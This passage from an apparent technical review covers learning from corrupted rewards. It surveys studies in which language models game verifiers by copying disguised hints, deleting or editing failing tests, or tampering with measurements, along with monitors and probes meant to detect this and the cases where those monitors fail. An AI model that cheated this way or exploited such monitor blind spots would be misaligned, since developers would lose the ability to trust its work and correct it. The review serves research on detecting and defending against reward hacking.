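| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six larger and five smaller models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The mixed panel of large and small models had the highest number of effective votes, a measure of how much separate evidence a panel provides, because large and small models mostly fail on different questions. It was still less accurate than the three strong models alone. A weak judge can add separate evidence that is mostly noise.

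A low average correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. An attacker who manipulated only a few judges might produce that pattern.

A single verifier's verdicts can also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula above, the eight verdicts then give about as much information about the verifier's error rate as 1.7 independent ones. They also found that studies disagree about whether correcting for correlated judges improves the combined verdict, and that nobody has tested such a correction in reinforcement learning. The problem is worse when a model is trained on the majority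 vote of its own answers, because every vote comes from the same model.

### Can the agent discover that its sources are dependent?

With three sources and two possible labels, the agent usually cannot tell from the labels whether the sources are independent. There are eight possible combinations of labels, and because their frequencies sum to one, only seven can vary freely. A model that assumes independence also has seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each source and the share of good states, so it can usually fit the data perfectly even when the sources are not independent.

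A fourth source makes some checking possible, but in one simulation study the standard checks identified the wrong pair of sources more often than the right one. Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated four medical tests in 504 settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. Tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same sick patients, while tests 3 and 4 were independent. The researchers then analysed the data as if all four tests were independent and applied the checks. The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of cases, but they identified tests 1 and 2 as the dependent pair in only 10% to 12% of cases, and tests 3 and 4 in 50% to 65%.

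The likely reason is that when tests 1 and 2 miss the same patient, their agreement makes the patient look healthy. Tests 3 and 4 correctly come out positive, but the analysis counts both results as false alarms. It therefore overrates the dependent tests, 1 and 2, and underrates tests 3 and 4. In the simulations, the analysis typically overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by 9 percentage points, and in the worst cases by about 40. Similarly, a robot with two sensors that fail together in the shower could conclude that the person correcting it is the unreliable source.

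Comparing sources works much better when we know which ones are dependent. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues found that estimates improved substantially when the analysis included the right dependencies between tests. When the dependencies had to be inferred from the data, the analysis did reasonably well if they existed only among sick patients, but often failed to converge in more complex cases. Doctors can sometimes work out the dependencies from biology, for instance when two tests detect antibodies to the same infection, and a robot's designers could work them out from its wiring.

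A second source may help even when it is wrongly assumed to be independent. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, another simulation study, found that treating imperfect tests as independent gave much better estimates than treating one of them as the truth, even when the tests were dependent.

Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples, which shows how accurate each judge is and which mistakes they share. The set can be fairly small. In Kohli's data, the estimated number of effective votes became stable after about 200 examples. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules that discount dependent judges, and the majority vote did best on all eight collections of factual claims they tested.

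## Judging feedback by the learner's internal signals

An agent can compare feedback sources only if it has more than one, and often it doesn't. Some researchers therefore look for evidence inside the learner. False feedback changes an agent's policy, and a language model that cheats may compute its answers differently from one that solves the problem. If either leaves a recognisable trace, the agent could use it to judge its feedback.

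The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that nobody can tell the original house from the mirror house by the robot's internal state alone. A method needs something more, such as an assumption about how false feedback affects learning, labelled examples, or knowledge that a language model acquired from text before the rewards began.

### Trusting feedback that leads to steady learning

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent learns steadily from reliable feedback, while misleading feedback keeps destabilizing its policy. The paper's method, the *Monitor-Trust-Regulator*, needs neither trusted examples nor a second source.

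The monitor tracks three quantities over the last 50 updates:

- *Policy drift* is how much the policy changes from one update to the next.
- *Action consensus* is how consistently the policy prefers the same action in a state.
- *Entropy variance* is how much the policy's uncertainty fluctuates. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often.

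Every 1,000 steps, a program sorts these measurements into two clusters, one stable and one unstable. The trust weight w(u) of an experience u is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable cluster. This weight scales the ordinary learning update:

θ_new = θ − η · w(u) · ∇L(u; θ)

θ stands for the agent's parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the training loss. With a weight of 0.1, the agent learns a tenth as much from the experience as it otherwise would. The weight can rise again, so an early misjudgement may not be permanent.

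Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. In 30% of steps, they replaced the true reward with a random number from the normal range of rewards. In a second test, they did this only in one region of the state space.

| Where rewards were corrupt | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
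| Everywhere | PPO | 804.6 | 136.6 | 383.1 |
| Everywhere | PPO with trust weights | 854.4 | 103.3 | 633.5 |
| Everywhere | PPO with trust weights from policy drift alone | 836.5 | 77.6 | 710.7 |
| One region of states | PPO | 1054.0 | 181.6 | – |
| One region of states | PPO with trust weights | 1914.3 | 158.4 | – |

With corruption everywhere, the mean rose by about 50. With only five runs per method, the standard error of that difference is about 77, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The worst case improved more, but it improved most when the method used policy drift alone. The main result's figures exactly match those of a version that used drift and entropy but not action consensus, so the result seems to come from that version. The gain with corruption in one region is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

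In both tests, however, the corrupt rewards were random values, not inflated ones that an agent would seek out. If m is the average of the random values, a state with true reward Ṙ has an average reading of

0.7 · Ṙ + 0.3 · m

When this applies everywhere, it leaves the states in the right order, as constant-rate noise does in a reward of 0 or 1. Corruption in only one region can change the order. On a scale from 0 to 1 with m = 0.5, a state worth 0 in the region averages 0.15 and a state worth 1 averages 0.85. But no corrupt state looks better than the best sound one, so the agent has no incentive to enter the region and stay there.

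The shower does this. Its sensor always reads 1, so the robot's policy there soon stops changing, and all three signals would put the shower in the stable cluster.

Zhang and colleagues also tested reversed rewards, which is closer to the mirror-image world. For the first 30% of training, the agent received −r instead of r. Average trust was low at first and rose after the true rewards returned. Until they returned, the agent's history was the same as in a world whose designers wanted the opposite. The low trust is therefore more likely to have come from policies changing a lot early in training, whatever the rewards are, than from the agent noticing the reversal. A run with correct rewards from the start could have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They report the average trust in each phase but not how often individual corrupt rewards received low weights, so the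 rates of missed tampering and false alarms remain unknown.

### The entropy test has no clean control

The same problem affects an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a small network to sort inputs into ten classes. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they changed the label 3 to 8 and the label 5 to 6. They then restored the correct labels, and the network reached about 98% accuracy.

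Zhang and colleagues recorded the average entropy of the network's predictions throughout training. It fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low afterwards. They take this as a sign of "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the early errors had a lasting effect on the network even though its answers were right again. They also used the entropy at each step to guess whether the step came from the phase with wrong labels, with an AUC of 0.81.

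But entropy also falls in ordinary training, because a network becomes more confident as it learns. If entropy fell at every step of a run with perfect labels, it would separate the first 30% of steps from the rest with an AUC of 1. Zhang and colleagues describe no control run with perfect labels, so the 0.81 may show only that entropy can distinguish early steps from late ones. Low entropy at the end is also to be expected from any network that is right 98% of the time.

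Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of corruption they tested. They do not claim that the signals would be enough against an adversary who adapts to them, because the learner's internal behaviour may then contain no usable information about which feedback to believe. Any attacker who kept the false rewards consistent could probably exploit this weakness, even without knowing the method.

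### Gradient fingerprints

A language model has already learned a lot from text when reinforcement learning starts, so its internal computations can reflect more than its rewards. Suppose a mathematics problem contains the right answer disguised as a problem number. A model can solve the problem, or it can copy the number and write a plausible solution around it. The verifier gives both responses a reward of 1, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart, but the model computes them differently.

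Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, try to detect this difference. For each answer, they calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. This direction of change is a gradient, and their hypothesis is that cheating and honest answers produce different gradients. The method has four steps:

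1. Pick the five layers of the network where the internal representation changes most from the layer before.
2. Add a small set of adjustable parameters to each of these layers and calculate the gradient for those parameters only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by a random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's *fingerprint*.
4. Sort all the fingerprints into two clusters, and have someone inspect the 16 answers closest to the centre of each.

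An answer's score depends on its distances to the two centres. If d_hack and d_honest are the squared distances, the score is

exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

The method therefore needs only 32 inspected answers, but it can't work without them. Clustering may find two kinds of answers, but the fingerprints don't show which kind the designers want. The labels serve the same purpose as the assumption that a taster is better than chance.

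Wang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming problems with disguised hints, and on multiple-choice logic puzzles where a model can earn a reward by guessing. To check whether a model had relied on a hint, they replaced the hint with a wrong one. If the model's answer then became wrong, they counted the original answer as reward hacking. For the puzzles, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

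Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector finds. Gradient fingerprints scored around 0.8 on the puzzles and the programming problems. A language model that read the answers scored about 0.4 and 0.1, although it had no labelled examples and was far from the strongest available model. On the mathematics problems, the fingerprints did well early in training and then failed:

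| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Clusters of internal representations | Clusters of text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, 92% of the answers were hacks. Wang and colleagues explain that the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size, so it misclassifies many answers when almost all are of one kind. If it split 1,000 answers evenly, for example, the group labelled honest would contain at least 420 of the 920 hacks. The researchers consider late detection less useful because a developer should already have intervened. In this experiment, the developer would have had fewer than 20 training steps to do so.

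The number of clusters can also be wrong. On the logic puzzles, a third group of fingerprints appeared by step 25, and the F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

The inspection step is not fully reliable. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 acted as the human inspector. On the programming problems, it judged 94% to 100% of the inspected answers in the better cluster to be honest, but the test with wrong hints put the share at only 55% to 59%. The inspector still identified the better cluster correctly, which is all the method requires. However, an agent that treated everything in that cluster as sound feedback would accept many false rewards.

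The scores are still good enough to improve a training set. When Wang and colleagues used them to select mathematics answers for further training, 88% of the selected answers passed the test with wrong hints. The figure was 71% for a rival method, which measures how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer.

### Monitoring activations

Reading a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through its layers as it writes, takes less computation because the model produces them anyway. A monitor can use them to raise the alarm before the answer is finished. It could also ask the model whether it cheated, but that relies on the model answering honestly.

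Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They recorded both versions' activations in the last four layers and passed them through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart. For a new answer, the monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over all words and layers and flags the answer if the average reaches 0.5.

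Nobody has to label individual answers for this, but the developers need a model that they know to be a reward hacker. Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, in which reward hacking made up 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training examples. They took GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the truth:

| Share of reward-hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
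| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high F1 scores may partly reflect the effects of a particular training set rather than hacking. The classifier learned to identify which version of the model had produced an activation, and every answer from the hacking version counted as a hack, including any honest ones. The monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, which fits either explanation.

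The signal's timing also varied by model, peaking early in Llama's reasoning and then fading, but growing towards the end of Qwen's. A monitor that watched only the first hundred words would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues note that they used one collection of reward-hacking examples and only a few models, and that the judge may be unreliable.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, in which the model Qwen3.5-27B used tools for up to 120 turns. Some of their 24 training transcripts were of programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They defined a "hacking" direction as the difference between the model's average activation in passages where it cheated and its average activation in passages where it openly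 declined to.

The two kinds of passages had a lot in common, probably because both mark a point where the model decides how to finish the task. A monitor trained only on cheating passages could therefore mistake any such decision for cheating. Meek and colleagues also observed that the signal was especially volatile just before a hack, so an average over many words might hide a short spike.

The labels were a weak point here too. Another language model supplied them, and it agreed with human annotators with an F1 score of 0.784. It labeled some passages as hacking when the model being studied had only considered a hack, and sometimes had gone on to reject it. An agent that distrusted its feedback whenever it thought about cheating would discard rewards it had earned honestly.

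### Attempted cheating and false rewards

Even a perfect detector of reward hacking would not be a perfect detector of false rewards. Consider a model that writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of visible tests, while the designers want a program that works in general:

| What the model does | Observed reward | Has it tried to cheat? | Is the reward false? |
|---|---|---|---|
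| Writes a correct program | 1 | No | No |
| Writes a faulty program in good faith, and the tests miss the fault | 1 | No | Yes |
| Deletes the test that its faulty program would fail | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes one test, but the program fails another | 0 | Yes | No |

The last two rows matter to a developer who wants to discourage cheating, but an agent deciding which of its rewards to believe should look at the middle two. The reward of 0 in the last row is correct, and the agent should learn from it.

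Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how much the choice of labels affects a detector. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by the model Qwen3-8B, which was told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest. One set of labels marked every attempted shortcut, and the other marked only shortcuts where the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set.

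Their monitor gives every word fragment a score based on the activations in two layers, and averages the eight highest scores. When the model could edit the tests, the two sets of labels led to very different detectors:

| Labels used in training | AUC for attempted shortcuts | AUC for successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| All attempted shortcuts | 0.981 | 0.721 |
| Successful exploits only | 0.650 | 0.968 |

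Another version, which read the finished program in a separate pass, did even worse when trained on successful exploits. Its AUC for attempted shortcuts was 0.133, so it usually rated an attempted shortcut as less suspicious than an honest solution to the same problem. This is probably because only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in the training data with editable tests were successful exploits, so more than 97% of them counted as innocent behaviour. The difference was smaller when the model could not edit the tests, because most of its shortcuts then succeeded.

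Jiang and colleagues conclude that monitors should learn from attempted exploits, which makes sense for discouraging cheating. But attempts are the wrong target for a reliability estimate. The label for successful exploits is not quite right either, because it covers only deliberate shortcuts and leaves out faulty programs that pass by luck, whose rewards are just as false.

The activations also added less than one would expect from the high scores. On all the test problems together, the monitor reached an AUC of 0.987, a classifier using 22 simple features of the finished files reached 0.985, and the two combined reached 0.997. When the model could edit the tests, 98% of its shortcuts changed them, which is visible in the files. The main advantage of activations is that they are available sooner. Three quarters of the way through the model's last turn, the monitor already had an AUC of 0.949.

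Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, and most of their results come from one fairly small model. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that high scores on stored examples poorly predict how well a monitor performs once developers use it to alter training rewards.

### Detecting tampered measurements

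An older line of research directly studies whether a good result is real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers a task whose outcome nobody can observe directly, so the designers rely on several measurements. When all the measurements are good, the case is a *real positive* if the outcome is also good and a *fake positive* if the outcome is bad. If the measurements determine the reward, a fake positive produces a false reward.

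Their simplest dataset consists of short programs about a vault with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber each carry out a few actions, and then the program takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printout of the contents mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and prints the contents, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

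Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements from the program. Inferring that the diamond is gone and that someone has changed the print function helps the model predict a good printout for an empty vault. The model's activations may therefore contain the true outcome, although nobody gave the model that information. The post that introduced the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, similarly says that an AI system that tampers successfully has information its overseer lacks, namely that the measurements are false, and that the challenge is to extract it.

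The method needs a *trusted set* of simple cases in which the designers know that nobody has tampered. The vault's trusted set contains 5,000 programs. Another 20,000 untrusted programs include fake positives, but the detector has no labels showing which ones they are. Simply training a *probe*, a classifier that reads the activations, to recognise good outcomes in the trusted set may fail, because "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are good" are always true together in that set. The probe may learn either, and if it learns the second, it will accept every fake positive.

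Roger and colleagues tried several ways around this:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* uses untrusted cases where the measurements disagree, for example because the printout mentions a diamond but the hardness is too low. A probe learns to distinguish these failed attempts from trusted cases, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.
- *Dirtiness probing* compares trusted and untrusted cases where all the measurements are good. It relies on fake positives looking more unusual than real ones.
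- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the direction in the activations that encodes whether all the measurements are good. It then trains a probe on the trusted set, so that the probe has to find some other difference.

These methods beat the simple approaches on the vault programs. On a set of stories about an AI system that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors, probing for evidence of tampering worked best, but it still did far worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes. Some of the simple approaches did worse than chance on these stories, because what they had learned from the trusted stories tended to predict the wrong outcome in the others.

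In the dataset most like the verifiers used in language-model training, the task is to judge whether a program is correct, given its results on a few tests. A fake positive is a wrong program that passes them all. None of the special methods did better than the simple ones. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the model, which was bad at predicting the test results. A current model would be much better at this, so the special methods may do better with one. However, these programs also contain no traces of failed tampering for a probe to learn from.

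That could be a problem for the robot as well. If it had three sensors in the bathroom and water sometimes disabled only one, the disagreements between them would show how a wet sensor affects the robot's internal representations. If water always disabled all three at once, there would be no disagreements to learn from. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected more generally that robust and redundant measurements cannot be built for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do.

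*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) addresses the ambiguity of the trusted set. Its method trains several classifiers that all fit the trusted cases but confidently disagree about some of the others. Ideally, one learns to recognise the diamond and another good measurements. The method performed strongly on measurement-tampering detection, but because all the classifiers fit the trusted cases equally well, choosing the right one still requires further information.

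### Looking for unfamiliar mechanisms

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses a trusted set to learn what a model's normal processing looks like, and flags outputs that the model produces in some other way. This makes it broader than methods that look for a particular kind of cheating. Like the anomaly detectors for rewards, it needs no examples of corruption.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested this idea on models trained to answer questions differently depending on whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. The detector is given trusted cases that show one kind of behaviour and has to flag cases that show the other. In the *online* version of the task, it learns from the trusted cases only. In the *offline* version, it also has the unlabelled test cases, much as a developer might collect suspicious examples over time to improve a detector.

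A high score on this task may mean little, however. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector can score perfectly just by noticing which name is in the prompt, without detecting anything about how the model arrives at its answer. EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with many names, none of which appear in both the trusted and the test cases. A detector that had seen only dry rooms could take a similar shortcut and flag the shower because it is wet. It would then also flag a reliable sensor in the garden on a rainy day.

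*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to compare the mechanisms that produce a model's outputs. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much a model's behaviour on one input would change if the model had learned more or less from another. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the same parameters in the same way, the influence between them should be strong. An output that is only weakly influenced by every trusted example probably comes from a different mechanism, even if the input looks ordinary.

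This comparison still depends on a trusted set that represents normal behaviour well. The detector may raise a false alarm if an honest solution uses a method that no trusted case required. If the trusted set contains false rewards, the mechanism that earns them counts as normal.

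## The case for limiting the damage without finding the corruption

In some judged sports, officials drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. A single bad mark then can't move the result far, so nobody has to decide which judge was biased. Similarly, an agent could learn without estimating how reliable its feedback is in each state, by using a method that loses little true reward as long as the corruption stays within some limit.

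### A budget for corruption

The simplest setting is the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed average reward. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of a website that chooses which advertisement to show and receives a reward when a visitor clicks on it. A competitor's bot can make an advertisement look unpopular by repeatedly triggering it without clicking.

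The adversary in their model can alter rewards in any round, but only within a total *budget* C across all rounds. Each round uses an amount equal to the largest change to any arm's reward, so turning one click into a non-click uses one unit.

A standard method, active arm elimination, tries all the arms in turn and tracks the average reward of each, with an interval around it that should contain the true average. When an arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the agent drops that arm for good. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) stresses that a small amount of corruption can defeat this method. The adversary only has to make the best arm look bad in the early rounds. The agent then drops it and loses reward in every later round.

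If the agent knows C, the repair is simple. Changes that add up to at most C can move an average of n readings by at most C/n, so the agent widens each interval to

√(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

on either side of the average, where T is the number of rounds and δ the accepted probability of failure. With a budget of 10, the second term is 0.1 after 100 readings and 0.01 after 1,000. The agent takes longer to drop bad arms, but it keeps the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. It never finds out which readings were false.

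Lykouris and colleagues also have a method for an agent that doesn't know C. It runs about log₂ T copies of the elimination method, or roughly 20 for a million rounds. Copy number ℓ chooses the arm with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the later copies rarely act. A copy that acts in one round out of 64 meets, on average, a 64th of the corruption. If C is 64, that is about one unit, which a slightly wider interval can absorb. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too. The regret is then at most of the order of

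Σ (K · C · log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a)

where the sum runs over all arms except the best, and Δ(a) is how far the average of arm a falls short of the best one. The regret grows in proportion to the corruption that actually occurred, although nobody told the agent how much that was.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose two arms have true rewards of 1 and 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The agent can only guess during that time, so it loses C/2 on average.

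A budget suits a burst of click fraud better than a permanent fault like the shower's, which sooner or later exceeds any fixed limit.

### When a fixed share of rewards is false

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) allows the corruption to continue forever. Each reward is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise an adversary can set it to any value. The corruption rate ε must be below one half.

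Their agent uses *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, discounting rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. An ordinary Q-learner uses every reward to update its estimates, so one enormous false reward could ruin them. The robust version keeps a list of past rewards for each state and action. It uses half of the list to set cut-offs for extreme rewards, then averages the rewards in the other half that lie between those cut-offs. This *trimmed mean* can still be far off in rare cases, especially while the list is short, so the agent replaces it with 0 if it falls outside a plausible range. The range narrows as the list grows.

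Maity and Mitra prove that the largest error in the agent's estimates has two parts. One shrinks roughly like 1/√T, as it would without corruption. The other is proportional to

σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

where σ bounds the size and spread of the genuine rewards and λ is the share of steps that the agent spends on its least-visited combination of state and action. The size of the false rewards doesn't appear in the formula. More data doesn't remove this part of the error, though, and halving it takes a corruption rate four times lower.

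No other method could do much better. Maity and Mitra construct two worlds whose corrupted rewards have the same distribution but whose correct estimates differ by about σ√ε/(1 − γ). This is a milder version of the mirror-image house. It depends on noise in the genuine rewards, which makes false ones harder to detect. Without such noise, the median equals the true reward when there are enough readings. For example, if five readings for baking are 0.7, 0.7, 0, 1 and 0.7, their mean is 0.62 but their median is 0.7.

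The method needs most of the readings in every state to be genuine, so it fails in the shower.

### Flipped answers from people

When designers can't write down a reward, they can ask people to compare two runs of an agent and learn the reward from the answers. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees each answer and can flip up to C of them over K episodes. The agent knows C and gets one answer per episode, which compares its latest run with a fixed reference run.

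Ni and Lai assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a run, and that a known formula converts the difference in reward between two runs into the probability that a person prefers one of them. The agent has to learn the weights. A flipped answer does the most harm when it concerns a combination of features on which the agent has little data, because few other answers contradict it, so the agent makes such comparisons count for less.

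This resembles a reliability estimate, but the agent decides how much a comparison counts before it sees the answer, so an honest answer and a flipped one would count equally. The rule limits the effect of any single answer without requiring the agent to judge which answers are false.

The agent tries to maximise its average return in the worst share α of runs, a common goal where rare disasters matter. The leading terms of the regret are

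(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where κ is a lower limit on how strongly the answers respond to small differences in reward. With α = 1, the goal is the ordinary average. With α = 0.1, the first term is about three times as large and the corruption term ten times as large, because an error about the rare bad runs now matters much more. For a fixed C, the loss per episode approaches zero as the episodes go on. If the adversary flips a fixed share of the answers, C grows with K and the guarantee no longer promises this. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the agent consistently had less regret than a version that counted all comparisons equally.

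### Reasoning from the attacker's aim

A budget allows any corruption up to some amount. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, sets no limit on the amount but assumes that the attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular *target policy*. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that lets the target policy beat every other policy by a chosen margin.

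Such an attacker leaves a trace. It stops on reaching the margin, so the policies it had to push down end up exactly one margin behind the target. Suppose a robot can polish the floor, with a true reward of 0.4, or bake, with a true reward of 0.7. The attacker wants polishing to appear better by a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that does this raises the reward for polishing by 0.2 and lowers the reward for baking by 0.2, so the robot observes 0.6 for polishing and 0.5 for baking.

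A robot that knows the margin can infer that the true rewards were 0.6 − a for polishing and 0.5 + a for baking, where a is zero or more. If it always polishes, it earns 0.6 − a, which could be very little and in this case would have been 0.4. If it divides its time equally, it earns 0.55 whatever a is, and no other division guarantees as much.

Banihashem and colleagues solve the same problem for many states at once. They prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much true reward as it appears to earn under the altered rewards. In an example with four states, the true scores were −0.42 for the target policy, 0.03 for the defence's policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

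The defence needs an upper limit on the margin. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the tampering and adopts the target policy. If it is too high, the agent may hedge against an attack that never took place. For instance, if the readings of 0.6 and 0.5 were correct, the robot would lose 0.05 per step by dividing its time equally. The agent can't tell from the readings which mistake it is making. An attacker who knows about the defence can also choose a wider margin, but this requires larger changes. The method does not apply to the shower, since a short circuit has no target policy and does not act to keep its changes small.

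### Choosing at random among good states

A quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. Quantilisation works in a setting where at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, the agent can stay in any state, and high rewards are common. It requires neither a limit on the total corruption nor an attacker with a plan. As an earlier section explained, in the same setting an agent that settles in the most promising state can lose almost everything to two corrupt states.

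Everitt and colleagues derive its regret in a few steps. Because high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states are on the list. At most q of them are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)|S|). In the worst case a corrupt state has a true reward of 0. Any other state on the list is worth at least δ. Writing x for the corrupt share q/|S|, the expected true reward per step is therefore at least

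δ · (1 − x/(1 − δ))

A higher threshold selects better states but makes the list shorter, so corrupt states make up more of it. Setting the derivative 1 − x/(1 − δ)² to zero gives the best threshold, δ = 1 − √x. The guaranteed reward is then (1 − √x)². Since nobody can earn more than 1 per step, the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Largest average regret |
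|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When two of a thousand states are corrupt, the bound on regret is 0.09, compared with 0.999 for the agent that settles in the most promising state. When two of only six states in a house are corrupt, the bound is 0.82, barely below the other agent's 0.83.

Choosing at random helps here because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a reward-seeking agent would choose. Everitt and colleagues note that random choice would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered by chance.

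Most learning agents already explore by acting at random some of the time, but this doesn't give the same protection. Suppose 100 doors lead out of a hallway. One leads to a kitchen with a true reward of 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a shower with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. The best-looking action leads to the shower, and so do 99% of the random ones. A *soft-max* agent, which prefers actions with higher estimates without always taking the highest, has the same problem, because nearly all the actions lead to the same corrupt state. The quantilising agent randomises over states instead of actions, so it picks the kitchen half the time.

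Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which read 1 but was worth 0, and up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Goal tiles | ε-greedy Q-learning | Soft-max | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
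| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The results for a single goal tile are odd. Only the goal and the corrupt tile lie above any of the three thresholds, so an agent that chose evenly between them should earn about 0.45 on average at each threshold. The program that Everitt and colleagues tested evidently didn't choose evenly. With more goal tiles the results are closer to the theory, but individual runs varied a lot because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

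In most real tasks, an agent can't earn a high reward by standing still. In the general version, the agent therefore chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. Otherwise, it might choose among many policies that all get their reward from the same corrupted state. The regret bound becomes much weaker, because an agent that travels between rewarding states spends little time in each. The agent would also have to evaluate every possible policy, and Everitt and colleagues leave a practical version to future research.

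Quantilisation also lowers observed reward. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored about 20% more than winning, and an agent would have to give up that extra reward to choose from a wide range of winning policies. That seems sensible to anyone who knows that circling is worthless.

### Rating one action while taking another

A quantilising agent may still pick a state in which it tampers with its own feedback. *Decoupled approval* changes the training so that the agent gains nothing by tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a supervisor rates actions by their overall consequences, and the agent learns to choose the highest-rated action at each step.

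Normally an agent takes an action and receives a rating of that same action. If the action is to press a button that adds 10 to the incoming rating, the agent receives a high rating for pressing the button and learns to press it again. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating. Decoupled approval is related to decoupled feedback, but its ratings concern another action in the same state.

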